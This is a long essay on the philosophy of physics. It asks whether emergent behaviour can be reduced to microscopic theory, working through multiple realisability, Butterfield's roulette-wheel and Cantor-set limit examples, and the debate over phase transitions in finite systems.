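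In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) defend an account of this kind, arguing that its supposed difficulties either turn out not to be problems or are philosophical questions that don't refute it. Kaiser, in *Why It Is Time to Move Beyond Nagelian Reduction*, grants that Nagel's followers can answer several of the usual objections, but thinks that logical relations between theories have little to do with how biologists work. This is a serious objection to Nagel's model as a description of research, but it matters less for emergence, because we can ask whether a statement about cells follows from statements about molecules even if no biologist has tried to derive it.

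### Pegs and money

The best-known argument against reduction starts from multiple realisability. The philosopher Hilary Putnam illustrated it in 1975 with a cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side. It fits through a square hole one inch wide, but not through a round hole one inch across, because the diagonal of its face is about 1.3 inches. Putnam thought that the sizes and shapes explain this, and that a description of every particle in the peg and the board would be a "terrible" explanation or no explanation at all. Pegs made of many different materials would behave in the same way.

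In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) applied a similar idea to laws. His example was Gresham's law, that if two coins have the same face value, people spend the one with less valuable metal and keep the other. Every payment is a physical event, but people have paid with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. A physical description that covered all possible payments would be a long list joined by "or". Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if such a list picked out a natural kind of physics, meaning a kind that appears in physical laws. If it does not, the bridge statements are not laws, and economics does not reduce to physics.

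Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, answered both of them. Suppose that a higher-level law says that everything with property P comes to have property Q. P can take the physical forms A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ, and Q the forms B₁ to Bₙ. We can derive the law as follows:

1. By physical law, A₁ leads to B₁, A₂ leads to B₂, and so on.
2. So if something has A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ, it comes to have B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₙ.
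3. Something has P if and only if it has A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ.
4. Something has Q if and only if it has B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₙ.
5. So if something has P, it comes to have Q.

Fodor accepts that this kind of reasoning is valid, but denies that the second step states a law. He thinks it is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but not a law that sunlight on plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat. Sober questions whether the conclusion is inexplicable just because its derivation is "peppered with the word 'or'". He also doubts that laws can't contain lists, since water at normal pressure boils at 101 degrees Celsius, at 102 degrees and so on, and "above 100 degrees" is shorthand for all these cases. In 1998 Fodor had allowed a list in a bridge law only if the list also appears in laws at its own level, as the list of temperatures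 presumably does. Sober agrees that the two kinds of list differ, but doesn't see why the difference matters.

Sober is clearly right about deduction. Statements 3 and 4 are definitions of the form that a definitional extension needs. Fodor's stricter sense of "reduce" also requires the definitions to be laws that connect natural kinds, which is close to the condition Nagel added. Fodor's argument may succeed against reduction in that sense, but it doesn't show that we can't deduce Gresham's law from physics. We couldn't deduce it if the list of possible kinds of money were endless, unless we allowed infinitely long definitions, which belong to the topic of supervenience. We also couldn't deduce it if it has exceptions, as Fodor expects of laws outside basic physics, but we could still try to deduce how often it holds.

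Sober replies to Putnam that an explanation can tell us more than we want to know and still be an explanation. The peg's green colour doesn't explain why it fits the square hole, because colour has no influence on the result. The particles do influence it, since they make the peg rigid and give it its size. Sober thinks the preference for a general explanation or a detailed one is a matter of taste.

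Sober's example of smoking suggests that choosing between a higher-level and a lower-level explanation isn't only a matter of taste. Suppose all cigarette smoke contains one of two carcinogens, and one is more dangerous than the other. A smoker's chance of getting cancer then depends on which one he inhales, so saying only that he smoked leaves out something relevant to his risk. By contrast, once we know the dimensions of a rigid peg, knowing about its particles doesn't help us predict whether it will fit. Putnam was therefore right that we can ignore the particles for that purpose, but it doesn't follow that an explanation in terms of them fails.

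Sober also argues against the anti-reductionists from a premise they usually accept, that the complete physical state of a system determines its higher-level properties at that time. If it does, adding those properties to a complete physical description can't change the probability of anything that happens later. Sober calls this a kind of reductionism, though not the kind that Putnam and Fodor attacked.

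### Local reductions

Kim accepted that pain has different physical forms in different species, but he thought we should still reduce it within each species, human pain to one type of neural state and octopus pain to another. He compared pain to jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all the jade we had tested were jadeite, we would have learned little about nephrite. Similarly, if pain has nothing physical in common across species, what we learn from humans gives us no reason to expect the same of octopuses. Kim concluded that pain in general isn't the sort of property that appears in laws.

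Sober replies that there is more than one question about reduction. If psychologists explain something by pain in general, reducing human pain doesn't reduce that explanation. Human pain may also differ physically from one person to another, or in one person over time, so each local reduction might cover very little. Butterfield doesn't object to local reductions and thinks we should find out how widely each one holds.

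These replies have not ended the dispute. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, found Kim's criticism of the original argument persuasive, but argued that much of the anti-reductionist position survives it. Fodor wrote in 1997 that he was still strongly inclined to think that multiple realisability refutes the reduction of psychology "once and for all" (quoted in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*). Anti-reductionists can answer Kim that if a generalisation about pain holds in many species, calling pain unfit for laws doesn't explain why. Kim's defenders can ask why we should expect it to hold in an unstudied species if the mechanisms have nothing in common.

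Some anti-reductionists now argue that physics can't even describe the patterns that higher-level sciences find. They say a list of neural states doesn't show what those states share. Sober illustrates the point by noting that nobody would learn what pineapples and prime numbers have in common from the answer that each is "a pineapple or a prime number". But he objects that the argument changes the subject from explaining a pattern to describing it.

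Butterfield's account allows a further answer, because a definition can describe a causal role instead of listing physical states. We can define being in pain as having some physical property that tissue damage typically causes and that typically makes an animal avoid what caused the damage. This definition is short, covers both humans and octopuses, and states what their different neural states have in common. But it requires either a logic in which T_b can refer to properties in general or some set theory. We must also describe the role in terms of T_b, which is feasible for damage and avoidance but much harder for money, whose role depends on what people believe and agree to. We would first have to define beliefs and agreements in the same way, level by level, and nobody has done this for Gresham's law.

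## Can behaviour be emergent and still be deduced from the microscopic theory?

Gresham's law can't show us whether a behaviour is still emergent once it has been deduced, because nobody has deduced the law from physics. We need examples in which the deduction is complete. One general reason to doubt that such examples exist is that a valid deduction adds no content to its premises, so it seems that nothing novel could be deduced. Butterfield raises this puzzle himself, and notes that many writers who associate emergence with novelty conclude that emergent behaviour must be irreducible.

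He answers with two claims about systems with some number N, such as the number of particles. The first is that if we let N go to infinity, we can deduce behaviour that is novel and robust in a strong sense, which we couldn't do for any finite N. The second is that a weaker version of the behaviour still appears at finite N. He considers only this weaker version physically real. Other philosophers dispute this for boiling and magnetism.

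The puzzle seems to confuse whether a conclusion adds content to its premises with whether a system's behaviour is novel compared with that of other systems. For example, a circle can be the limit of a sequence of polygons drawn inside it. We can deduce from a description of the sequence that the circle has no corners. This conclusion adds nothing to the description, but the circle still differs from every polygon in the sequence, since they all have corners.

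Someone who calls behaviour novel only if T_b can't define it can't give this answer. A reduction has to define every term of T_t in the language of T_b, so on that reading nothing could be both novel and reduced. The comparison class therefore has to be smaller than everything T_b can describe. In Butterfield's examples, it is the finite systems.

### The roulette wheel

The simplest example comes from probability theory. Johannes von Kries apparently had the idea in 1886, and Henri Poincaré later turned it into a theorem. A croupier spins a wheel with N equal arcs, alternately red and black, and we want to know the probability that it stops with a red arc at the pointer. We don't know how hard the croupier spins it or how friction slows it down, so we summarise both in a density f, which gives the probability per radian of stopping at each position. If every position were equally likely,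 f would be 1/(2π), or about 0.16, all the way round. We assume only that f changes by at most M per radian.

We can then work out how far the odds can be from even:

1. Each arc is 2π/N wide. We pair every red arc with the black arc that follows it, which gives N/2 pairs.
2. Each point in a red arc has a counterpart in the black arc, 2π/N further round. The values of f at these two points differ by at most M × 2π/N.
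3. The probabilities of the two arcs therefore differ by at most this amount times the width of an arc, or M(2π/N)².
4. Over all N/2 pairs, the probabilities of red and black differ by at most 2π²M/N.
5. The two probabilities add up to 1, so each is at most half this difference away from 1/2:

|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ π²M/N.

Suppose M is 0.1. The bias can then be quite strong. A density that rises and falls smoothly once round the wheel can make the most likely position more than four times as likely as the one opposite. Even so, the probability of red is within 2 percentage points of 1/2 with 50 arcs, and within 0.5 percentage points with 200. The true error may be much smaller. With the smooth bias, red is more likely than black in the pairs on one side of the wheel and less likely in those on the other, so the differences cancel.

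As N grows, the bound shrinks to zero, however large M is. We can therefore deduce exactly even odds in the limit for every density with a bounded slope. No infinite wheel corresponds to this limit, since nobody can divide a circle into infinitely many arcs of the same width. The probabilities also approach 1/2 without a sudden jump. Butterfield uses the example against philosophers who identify emergence with singular limits, in which the infinite system's value differs from the one that the finite systems approach.

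Before the limit, the odds are only approximately even. Butterfield observes that about 50 arcs bring them close enough for casinos to make a profit, and leaves casinos to judge how close the odds need to be, but we can estimate this. A European wheel has 18 red pockets, 18 black ones and a green one, so red, which pays even money, wins 18 times in 37, or 48.6 per cent of the time. A bias of about 1.4 percentage points towards one colour would wipe out the casino's advantage. If M is 0.1, the bound for 200 arcs rules out a bias this large, but the bound for 50 arcs is too loose to do so.

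The mathematician Eberhard Hopf kept the number of arcs fixed and increased the wheel's initial speed. If friction slows the wheel at a constant rate, the angle it turns through grows with the square of the initial speed. At twice the speed, the range of speeds that brings a particular arc to the pointer is therefore only half as wide, so small differences between spins matter more. Hopf proved that the stopping position becomes evenly distributed as the speed increases, even if the wheel is unbalanced. In 1986 Joseph Keller gave a similar analysis of coin tossing. If we plot a coin's rate of spin against its upward speed, the tosses that land heads and tails form alternating strips, which get thinner as either quantity increases.

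### Which comes first, the arcs or the bias?

We can also prove something that sounds like the opposite of Poincaré's theorem. Let x be the angle from the centre of one of the red arcs, and suppose the density is

f(x) = (1 + cos(Nx/2)) / 2π.

This density has a peak in the middle of every red arc and falls to zero in the middle of every black one. Integrating it over the red arcs gives a probability of red of 1/2 + 1/π, or about 0.82, for every N. Adding arcs doesn't change this, because the density then has a peak in each new red arc too. With narrower peaks, we could bring the probability of red as close to 1 as we like.

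The two results don't conflict, because the steepest slope of this density is N/4π, which grows with the number of arcs. It is about 4 for 50 arcs and 16 for 200. In Poincaré's theorem, M stays the same as N increases. The difference lies in the order of the words "every" and "there is":

- For every M and every margin of error, there is a number of arcs beyond which all densities with slope at most M give even odds to within that margin.
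- For every number of arcs, there is a density, with some maximum slope M, that makes the odds far from even.

In the first statement, we choose the number of arcs after we know M. For instance, if M is 0.1 and we want to be within one percentage point, 100 arcs are enough. In the second, somebody chooses the density after we have built the wheel. In the same way, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

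Butterfield thinks this explains part of the controversy about reduction. Exactly even odds follow if T_b covers the limit, but not if it covers only wheels with a finite number of arcs. People often identify theories by loose labels such as "statistical mechanics", which don't specify whether the limit is included. Two people who accept the same theorems can therefore disagree about whether a behaviour is reducible.

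### The Cantor set

Butterfield's second example, from geometry, is a stronger case of novelty. We start with the line from 0 to 1, remove the middle third, then remove the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. Stage N consists of 2^N intervals, each of length 3^−N, so their total length is (2/3)^N. The points that survive every stage form the Cantor set, which contains infinitely many points but no intervals, and has length zero.

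To give the Cantor set a dimension, we can use a fact about ordinary shapes. If we make a line three times as long, it contains three copies of the original. A square with sides three times as long contains 3² = 9 copies, and a cube contains 3³ = 27. The exponent is the dimension in each case. If we make the Cantor set three times as long, we get only two copies of the original, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 2 to 3. Its dimension d therefore satisfies 3^d = 2, so

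d = log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63.

Each finite stage consists of ordinary intervals, so it has dimension 1 rather than this value. The value is also robust in some respects, since it is the same for enlarged and reduced copies of the set and under other standard definitions of fractional dimension. The Cantor set itself is robust too. We can make each stage by shrinking the previous one to a third of its size and putting a copy at each end of the original interval. Starting from a single point instead of the whole interval changes the early stages, but repetition removes the influence of the initial details, as it does with the wheel, and the stages approach the same Cantor set.

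Whether the limit agrees with the finite stages depends on the quantity we choose. The total length of the stages approaches zero, and the Cantor set has length zero, so the two agree. But every stage has dimension 1, while the Cantor set has dimension 0.63, so the limit is singular for dimension. In *On emergence in gauge theories at the 't Hooft limit*, Bouatta and Butterfield (2012) use a classification by the philosopher John Norton that distinguishes such agreement and disagreement from cases like the wheel, where no infinite system exists.

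We can find the exponent 0.63 at finite stages by counting how many boxes of a given length we need to cover the set, even though the dimension jumps from 1 to 0.63 only in the limit. The table compares stage 4, which has 16 intervals of length 1/81, with the Cantor set.

| Length of each box | Boxes needed for stage 4 | Boxes needed for the Cantor set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
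| 1/9 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/27 | 8 | 8 |
| 1/81 | 16 | 16 |
| 1/243 | 48 | 32 |
| 1/729 | 144 | 64 |

Down to a length of 1/81, the number of boxes doubles each time we make them three times smaller, giving an exponent of 0.63. Below that length, the number for stage 4 triples, as for any ordinary line, while the number for the Cantor set keeps doubling forever. Stage N therefore has the new exponent over N steps of magnification, and someone who can't see details smaller than 3^−N can't tell it from the Cantor set.

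Landsman (2013), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems*, separates two easily confused questions: whether we can derive a higher-level theory as a limit, and whether systems with large N behave approximately as that theory describes. Landsman uses a sequence of continuous functions whose limit has a jump to show that the answer to the second question can depend on what we compare. Similarly, the stages in constructing the Cantor set agree with it over a longer and longer range if we count boxes, but never get any closer to it if we record only whether the dimension is a whole number.

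Butterfield's second claim therefore needs checking for each system and each quantity. Landsman discusses quantum systems that seem at first to violate it badly, and argues that very small disturbances remove the discrepancy. Bouatta and Butterfield report a case in which the evidence is missing. Quarks have a kind of charge that comes in three "colours", and physicists also study hypothetical theories with N colours. In one simplified version, some hard calculations become exactly solvable when N is infinite. But Bouatta and Butterfield say that physicists know little about whether a weaker form of this solvability exists at finite N.

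### Where the models stop being realistic

These models stop describing anything physical long before N becomes infinite. Suppose we try to make a Cantor set from a metal bar one metre long by repeatedly cutting out the middle third of every piece. By stage 7 there are 128 pieces, each less than half a millimetre long. By stage 21 there are about two million, each about a tenth of a nanometre long. That is roughly the size of an atom, so the next stage would require us to divide single atoms.

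The wheel has the same problem, since the arcs on a rim two metres in circumference are as narrow as an atom when N is about ten billion. Hopf's version fails because the rim of a wheel that spun fast enough would move faster than light. In Butterfield's examples from quantum theory and statistical mechanics, N is the number of particles, and a big enough system would extend so far into space that the model could no longer ignore gravity.

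These failures don't undermine the claim about finite N, since the weaker behaviour appears well before they occur. Two hundred arcs are enough for nearly even odds, and seven stages are enough for a pattern that looks like a Cantor set from across a room. But the failures do mean that we can't regard the infinite case as what we would eventually find if we kept refining a real wheel or bar.

The distinction also helps with the question of whether natural objects such as coastlines and ferns are fractals, like the Cantor set. The philosopher Orly Shenker objected that they can't be, because they consist of atoms and so don't have similar structure at every scale. Butterfield agrees that a fractal never describes such an object exactly, but thinks it can be accurate enough over a limited range of scales. When copper builds up in branches around a small electrode, for example, the amount of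 copper within a radius R grows roughly as R^2.43. Doubling the radius gives about 5.4 times as much copper, compared with eight times as much for a solid ball.

In a survey of 96 physics papers that reported fractals, the data covered an average range of only 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about 20. A Cantor set covers that range in fewer than three stages. A factor of 20 is weak evidence that an exponent is robust, because many curves look like a power law over so short a range. Butterfield notes, however, that some experiments have measured power laws over much wider ranges, including one on glassy materials that covered thirteen powers of ten.

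### Emergence, or only robustness?

Butterfield concedes that even odds are neither novel nor surprising, although he finds it surprising that one can deduce them from an arbitrary density. This matters because his definition of emergence requires novelty as well as robustness. Finite wheels can also have even odds, for example when every stopping position is equally likely, so the value 1/2 isn't new at the limit. One could reply that the odds in the limit, unlike those of any finite wheel, are the same for every density we might have fixed in advance. But that is greater robustness, and calling it novelty would make the definition count one feature twice. The wheel is therefore a poor example of emergence, although it shows well that we can deduce robust behaviour.

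The Cantor set is a better example in this respect, since no finite stage of its construction has its dimension. The difficulty is with the reduction. Butterfield takes T_b to be the theory of fractional dimension and T_t to be the fractional values it assigns to particular sets, and remarks that T_b contains T_t. A critic could reply that this assumes the conclusion. Butterfield accepts that there is no reduction if T_b is only the traditional theory of dimension, which assigns whole numbers.

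A better choice for T_b would be the ordinary geometry of points and distances on a line, to which we can add two definitions. A point belongs to the Cantor set if and only if it belongs to stage N for every N. A set has dimension d if it consists of m separate copies of itself, each k times smaller, and m = k^d. Neither definition includes the number 0.63, which we get only by working out that m is 2 and k is 3. The reduction is then no more circular than the reduction of "less than" to addition. But the new dimension is then definable in T_b after all, so it is novel only in comparison with the finite stages.

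Including the limit in T_b doesn't beg the question about the wheel either. We already need calculus to add up a density over a finite number of arcs, and the bound π²M/N holds for every finite wheel. The limit follows from this bound without any assumption about infinite objects. The deduction does assume that M stays fixed as N grows, which mechanics doesn't imply. A dishonest builder could hide a magnet behind the pointer and another behind every red arc. Adding arcs would then add magnets and make the density steeper, as in the cosine example. To deduce even odds, we therefore have to supplement the mechanics of the wheel with an assumption about the particular system, as with the ergodic hypothesis.

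The deductions in these examples are at least exact. Most derivations in physics are less strict, and the philosopher Jonathan Bain has argued that physicists who reach a macroscopic theory through approximations and informal reasoning have not derived it at all. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* answers that most derivations in physics rely on approximations or added assumptions to some degree, and that how strictly we define a derivation matters little for emergence. It matters more for Butterfield, because his claim is specifically about deduction.

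### Is a limit necessary?

*Appearing Out of Nowhere* also considers the objection that Butterfield's examples all involve limits, so emergence may be compatible with reduction only in such cases. Butterfield set out to show only that emergence is not always a failure of reduction, and this would hold even if the objection were right. He also denies that emergence always involves a limit. In *Emergence and Reduction in Physics*, Palacios (2022) likewise argues that reduction is compatible with two kinds of emergence, one of which concerns the difference between systems with few components and systems with many.

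Simple examples that do not involve a limit support Butterfield here, provided we accept a modest standard of novelty. One is the motion of a glider in the Game of Life, although it is fragile. The pressure of an idealised gas is a better example because it is robust, follows from a finite formula, and is novel in the sense that a molecule alone in empty space has no pressure. Someone who finds pressure too ordinary to count as novel will want a feature that differs more sharply from anything in the comparison class. Taking a limit can produce such a feature, as with the dimension of the Cantor set, but a bar of metal can have that dimension only approximately, and only down to the size of its atoms.

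## Do phase transitions show that emergence needs an infinite system?

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale properties of a substance, such as boiling, freezing or the loss of magnetism in hot iron. When water boils at normal pressure, it turns into steam about 1,600 times less dense. In thermodynamics, physicists describe this change as an exact jump. But when they calculate the density from the behaviour of the molecules, they find an exact jump only if the number of molecules is infinite. A kettle of water has a finite number of molecules, so it seems to do something that the microscopic theory doesn't allow. Some philosophers conclude that phase transitions are emergent and can't be reduced to the behaviour of molecules.

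### Why a finite system has no exact jump

To work out the properties of a system at temperature T, physicists usually take these steps:

1. They list every state the system can be in, with its energy E.
2. They give each state the weight exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, so states with high energy count for less.
3. They add up the weights. The total is the partition function Z, and the probability of a state is its weight divided by Z.
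4. They take the logarithm of Z to get the free energy, F = −kT ln Z.
5. They read off measurable quantities from the slopes of F. In a magnet, the first derivative with respect to the magnetic field gives the magnetisation, apart from a minus sign. The second derivative gives the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnetisation responds to the field.

If a system has finitely many states, its partition function Z is a finite sum of exponentials. Exponentials are analytic, meaning they are so smooth that their derivatives at one point fix their values nearby. A finite sum of analytic functions is also analytic, and since Z is positive, so is its logarithm. The free energy F is proportional to that logarithm, so it has no corners. The magnetisation can jump only where F has a corner, so it cannot jump in a system with finitely many states.

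This argument holds under wide assumptions, although Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, admit that it isn't a rigorous theorem. Physicists were slow to accept it. At a 1937 meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals, Hendrik Kramers called a vote on whether an infinite system was needed. In 1944 Lars Onsager derived an exact phase transition from the partition function of a two-dimensional Ising lattice, the simple model of a magnet. His derivation used the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of particles N and the volume go to infinity while the density stays the same. Textbooks still teach that phase transitions can arise only in that limit, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) does.

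The philosopher Craig Callender turned the problem into a puzzle in 2001, with four statements that can't all be true:

- Real systems have finitely many particles.
- Real systems have phase transitions.
- A phase transition occurs when the partition function gives rise to a singularity, such as a corner in F.
- Statistical mechanics describes phase transitions by means of the partition function.

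### From one spin to many

We can watch a jump form in a very simple magnet. Suppose a single spin points up (+1) or down (−1) in a magnetic field B. Its energy is −μB if it points up and +μB if it points down, where μ is its magnetic strength. If we write h for μB/kT, the two weights are e^h and e^−h, and the average value of the spin is

(e^h − e^−h) / (e^h + e^−h) = tanh h.

This curve rises smoothly from −1 in a strong downward field, through 0, to +1 in a strong upward field.

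Suppose N spins are locked together, so they all point the same way. The block still has only two states, but the energies are N times as large, so the magnetisation per spin is tanh(Nh). The slope of this curve at zero field is N. The table shows the field needed at room temperature to bring the magnetisation to 96 per cent of its maximum, if each spin has the magnetic moment of an electron.

| Spins in the block | Field needed |
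|---|---|
| 1 | 890 tesla |
| 1,000 | 0.89 tesla |
| 1 million | 0.89 thousandths of a tesla |
| 1 billion | 0.89 millionths of a tesla |
| 10²³ | about 10⁻²⁰ tesla |

The Earth's field is about 50 millionths of a tesla, so a block of a billion spins already appears to flip suddenly when the field changes direction. But the curve of magnetisation against field is smooth for every finite N. The magnetisation jumps from −1 for every downward field to +1 for every upward one only in the limit of infinite N.

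In the real Ising model the spins aren't locked. Neighbours merely have lower energy, by an amount that depends on a coupling J, if they agree. For two spins, the five steps give a magnetisation per spin of

sinh 2h / (cosh 2h + e^(−2J/kT)).

This is nearly tanh h at high temperatures, as if the spins were independent, and nearly tanh 2h near absolute zero, as if they were locked together. A large lattice with two or more dimensions has a critical temperature that separates these two kinds of behaviour. Below it, most spins agree and the slope at zero field grows without limit as the lattice gets larger, while above it the slope stays bounded. In a single row of spins, the slope stays bounded at every temperature above absolute zero, so a row has no phase transition however long it is. The locked block therefore shows how a jump forms, but not why only some magnets have one.

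In 1952 Chen-Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee found a way to see the difference. F is a logarithm of Z, so it can be singular only where Z is zero or where zeros of Z come arbitrarily close. In a real field, Z is a sum of positive numbers and is never zero, but it can be zero if the field is complex. For the locked block, let z = e^(2h). Then Z is zero whenever z^N = −1, which happens at N evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. A real field corresponds to a positive real z, and zero field to z = 1. With four spins, the nearest zeros are 45 degrees around the circle from z = 1, and with 100 spins they are 1.8 degrees away. In the limit they reach z = 1, and F can have a corner there. For N independent spins, however, all the zeros lie at z = −1, opposite z = 1 on the circle, so adding spins never brings them closer.

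Lee and Yang proved that the zeros for an Ising magnet always lie on this circle. Below the critical temperature, the zeros approach z = 1 as the lattice grows, but above it a gap remains around z = 1.

### Batterman's case for singular limits

The philosopher Robert Batterman has done the most to defend the importance of singular limits, in which the infinite system differs from what the finite systems approach. In *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (2004), he argued that the thermodynamic limit is not regular at critical points, so the reduction of thermodynamics to statistical mechanics fails there. In the version published in 2005, he called phase transitions real physical discontinuities and said that thermodynamics is right to represent them as singularities. He also associated emergence with singular limits.

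Taken literally, this claim would make it hard to believe that a kettle contains a finite number of molecules. Butterfield reports that Batterman later qualified it, writing in 2010 that he had spoken "rather sloppily" of physical singularities and that it is better to think of a qualitative change in the system at a certain scale. Batterman also accepts that the water in a real kettle consists of finitely many molecules.

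His argument about explanation doesn't depend on the claim he withdrew. It concerns universality, the fact that very different materials behave alike near their critical points. Physicists explain this with the renormalization group. In an Ising lattice, for example, they replace each block of three by three spins with one spin that points the way most of the block does. This gives a coarser lattice with a new coupling between its spins, and they repeat the procedure. At the critical point there are clusters of aligned spins of every size, so the coarser lattice looks statistically like the original and the coupling stays the same. Physicists call such a coupling a fixed point. Many microscopic differences between materials shrink at every step, so different materials approach the same fixed point and behave alike at large scales.

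A finite lattice runs out of blocks after enough steps, so only an infinite one can stay the same for ever. In *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, Menon and Callender set out the argument that Batterman based on this in 2011. Universality is about a whole class of systems, and according to Batterman we need the infinite idealisation to see why approaching a fixed point makes them alike, even though we may be able to show that one large magnet behaves almost like an infinite one.

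The strength of this argument depends on how many grouping steps a finite system allows before it runs out of blocks. Suppose a magnet has 10⁸ atoms along each edge, which makes it a few centimetres across. If each step groups three atoms or blocks in every direction, nearly 200 blocks remain along each edge after 12 steps. In the three-dimensional Ising model, the slowest-shrinking of these differences falls to about 40 per cent of its size at each step, so after 12 steps less than 2 parts in 100,000 remain. Two magnets that began with different interactions then have almost the same interactions between their blocks, which seems enough to explain why they behave alike.

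The rule for the new coupling can sometimes be derived on a finite lattice too. In a ring of spins with coupling K = J/kT, we can remove every second spin exactly, and the new coupling K′ satisfies tanh K′ = tanh² K. This rule is the same for a ring of eight spins and an infinite row. In two or three dimensions the calculations are approximate, and an infinite lattice makes them much easier, which may be why it seems indispensable.

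### What the limit says about large finite systems

Butterfield traces the apparent mystery to our choice of quantity, as with the Cantor set. The magnetisation of a finite magnet never jumps exactly, but at any field we can measure, the magnetisation of a block of 10²³ spins agrees with that of the infinite block to more decimal places than anyone could check. He concludes that physicists are justified in using the limit because it is convenient and accurate. He also considers whether a kettle's electromagnetic field might give it infinitely many degrees of freedom, but thinks there is good evidence that the field plays no part in boiling.

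Norton distinguishes two ways physicists may use a limit. An approximation describes the real system inexactly, while an idealisation introduces a second, imaginary system. We can use the curve with a jump as an approximate description of a finite magnet without supposing that an infinite magnet exists. This is also safer than introducing an infinite system, because infinite systems are easily confused with very large ones and can have much stranger properties than a discontinuity, as Norton warns in *Infinite idealizations* (2014) and in earlier work.

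Norton also thinks the dispute about reduction confuses two meanings of "level". One separates molecules from thermodynamics, and the other separates systems with few components from systems with many. A block of a billion spins behaves very differently from a single spin, although the same microscopic theory describes both. We can therefore call the near-jump novel compared with the behaviour of small systems and still deduce it from that theory.

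This helps with a dilemma that Franklin and Knox (2018), in *Emergence without limits*, raise for anyone who locates novelty in a limit. If nobody can explain why the limit works, its success is a mystery. If somebody can, the infinite system turns out to resemble large finite ones, and the novelty seems to disappear. The infinite system is indeed not novel compared with large finite systems, but it is still novel compared with single spins. Franklin and Knox suggest that the limit really demonstrates robustness, because it shows that the exact number of particles doesn't matter as long as it is large.

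Menon and Callender agree with Butterfield that phase transitions pose no threat to reduction. But he derives the exact jump by including the thermodynamic limit in the bottom theory T_b, which they call a cheat. The limit is mathematically equivalent to one in which ever more and ever smaller particles fill a fixed volume, so it describes continuous matter rather than atoms. They would instead use a theory of finitely many atoms to explain why treating a magnet or a kettle as infinite works so well.

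They compare this with the more familiar idealisation in thermodynamics that doubling the size of a system doubles its energy. This is never exactly true of a finite box of interacting particles, because particles near the surface have fewer neighbours. But the surface grows as the square of the box's length and the volume as the cube, so the relative error shrinks as the box gets larger. Nobody thinks that using this idealisation makes energy irreducible.

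The complaint about cheating is fair if Butterfield's deduction is meant to show that a theory of atoms describes an exact jump in a real magnet. It is weaker against the deduction itself, because the limit of tanh(Nh), like that of the roulette wheel's odds, follows by ordinary calculus. But we can't derive that any actual magnet has reached the limit.

### Can a finite kettle boil?

If only infinite systems have phase transitions, it seems that the finite amount of water in a kettle cannot boil. In 2006 the philosopher Paul Mainwood proposed a simple solution, which Butterfield and Bouatta endorse. He says that a finite system has a phase transition if and only if its free energy has a singularity in the thermodynamic limit. To exclude tiny systems, such as four spins in a square, we can add that N must be large or that the curve must be steep. These conditions are vague, as is the word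 "boil". Mainwood's proposal changes the third statement in Callender's puzzle, so that the singularity need not belong to the real system's partition function.

One weakness of Mainwood's proposal is that a finite system doesn't determine how we should enlarge it. If a magnetic bar is ten atoms wide and ten atoms thick and we extend only its length, the limit has no phase transition above absolute zero. If we extend it in every direction, the limit does have one. We therefore have to state the sequence of systems to apply Mainwood's condition, just as we have to state a comparison class to call a behaviour novel.

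The other weakness, which follows from a point Menon and Callender make, is that many systems have no well-defined thermodynamic limit. Galaxies are an example, because every star attracts every other at any distance. Very small systems are also a problem, because so many of their atoms are on the surface. Yet physicists speak of phase transitions in both, and some have developed definitions that don't need a limit.

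One definition of a phase transition in a finite system uses the curve of temperature against energy for an isolated system. Adding energy normally raises the temperature, but near a transition the temperature of a small system can fall as energy is added, so the curve bends back. In 2001 experimenters reported this for clusters of 147 sodium atoms close to melting. Another definition uses the zeros of the partition function. In a finite system none of them reaches the real axis, but we can check whether they line up at a right angle to it and become denser as particles are added. Menon and Callender conclude that no definition in statistical mechanics, finite or infinite, picks out exactly the changes classified as phase transitions in thermodynamics.

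Researchers are still developing definitions of phase transitions that apply to finite systems. *Criticality Beyond Nonanalyticity* (2026) treats a singularity in the infinite limit as one way to represent a phase transition, not as its definition, and finds signs of the transition in isolated finite systems. With 128,000 particles, the calculated curve is extremely close to the curve for an infinite system, and its steepest part becomes steeper as the number of particles grows. *Becoming large, becoming infinite* (2021) describes phase transitions in large finite systems as "incipient singularities". Both papers are consistent with the proof that the ordinary free energy of a finite system is smooth, but they suggest that physicists can define a phase transition without requiring that free energy to have a corner.

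### Gaining and losing a transition

The finite size of a real magnet sometimes has observable effects. As a magnet approaches its critical temperature, the correlation length, the distance over which its spins tend to point the same way, grows rapidly. This length would become infinite in an infinite magnet, but in a real magnet it can't exceed the magnet's size. When it becomes comparable to that size, the magnet stops behaving as if it were infinite, and the sharp peaks in quantities such as the susceptibility turn out to be rounded, though still tall and narrow. Physicists call such a change from one kind of critical behaviour to another "cross-over".

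In a magnet whose spins point only up or down, the correlation length is roughly the distance between atoms divided by t^0.63, where t is the fractional difference from the critical temperature. Suppose the critical temperature is 100 kelvin. In a cube with ten million atoms along each edge, a few millimetres across, the correlation length reaches the size of the cube only within about a billionth of a degree of the critical temperature, a range too narrow for ordinary experiments to detect. In a film 100 atoms thick, the correlation length reaches the film's thickness within about 0.07 degrees, which experimenters can easily measure.

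The film then behaves like a two-dimensional magnet. Its magnetisation had been vanishing roughly as the 0.33 power of the distance from the critical temperature, as in a thick magnet, but now vanishes as the 0.125 power. Butterfield and Bouatta describe this as losing one emergent behaviour and gaining another at finite N. Cross-over also counts against the idea that the infinite model is the true description of a magnet. The three-dimensional infinite model predicts the wrong power for a film very close to its critical temperature, and accounting for the film's finite thickness corrects the prediction.

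### Broken symmetry

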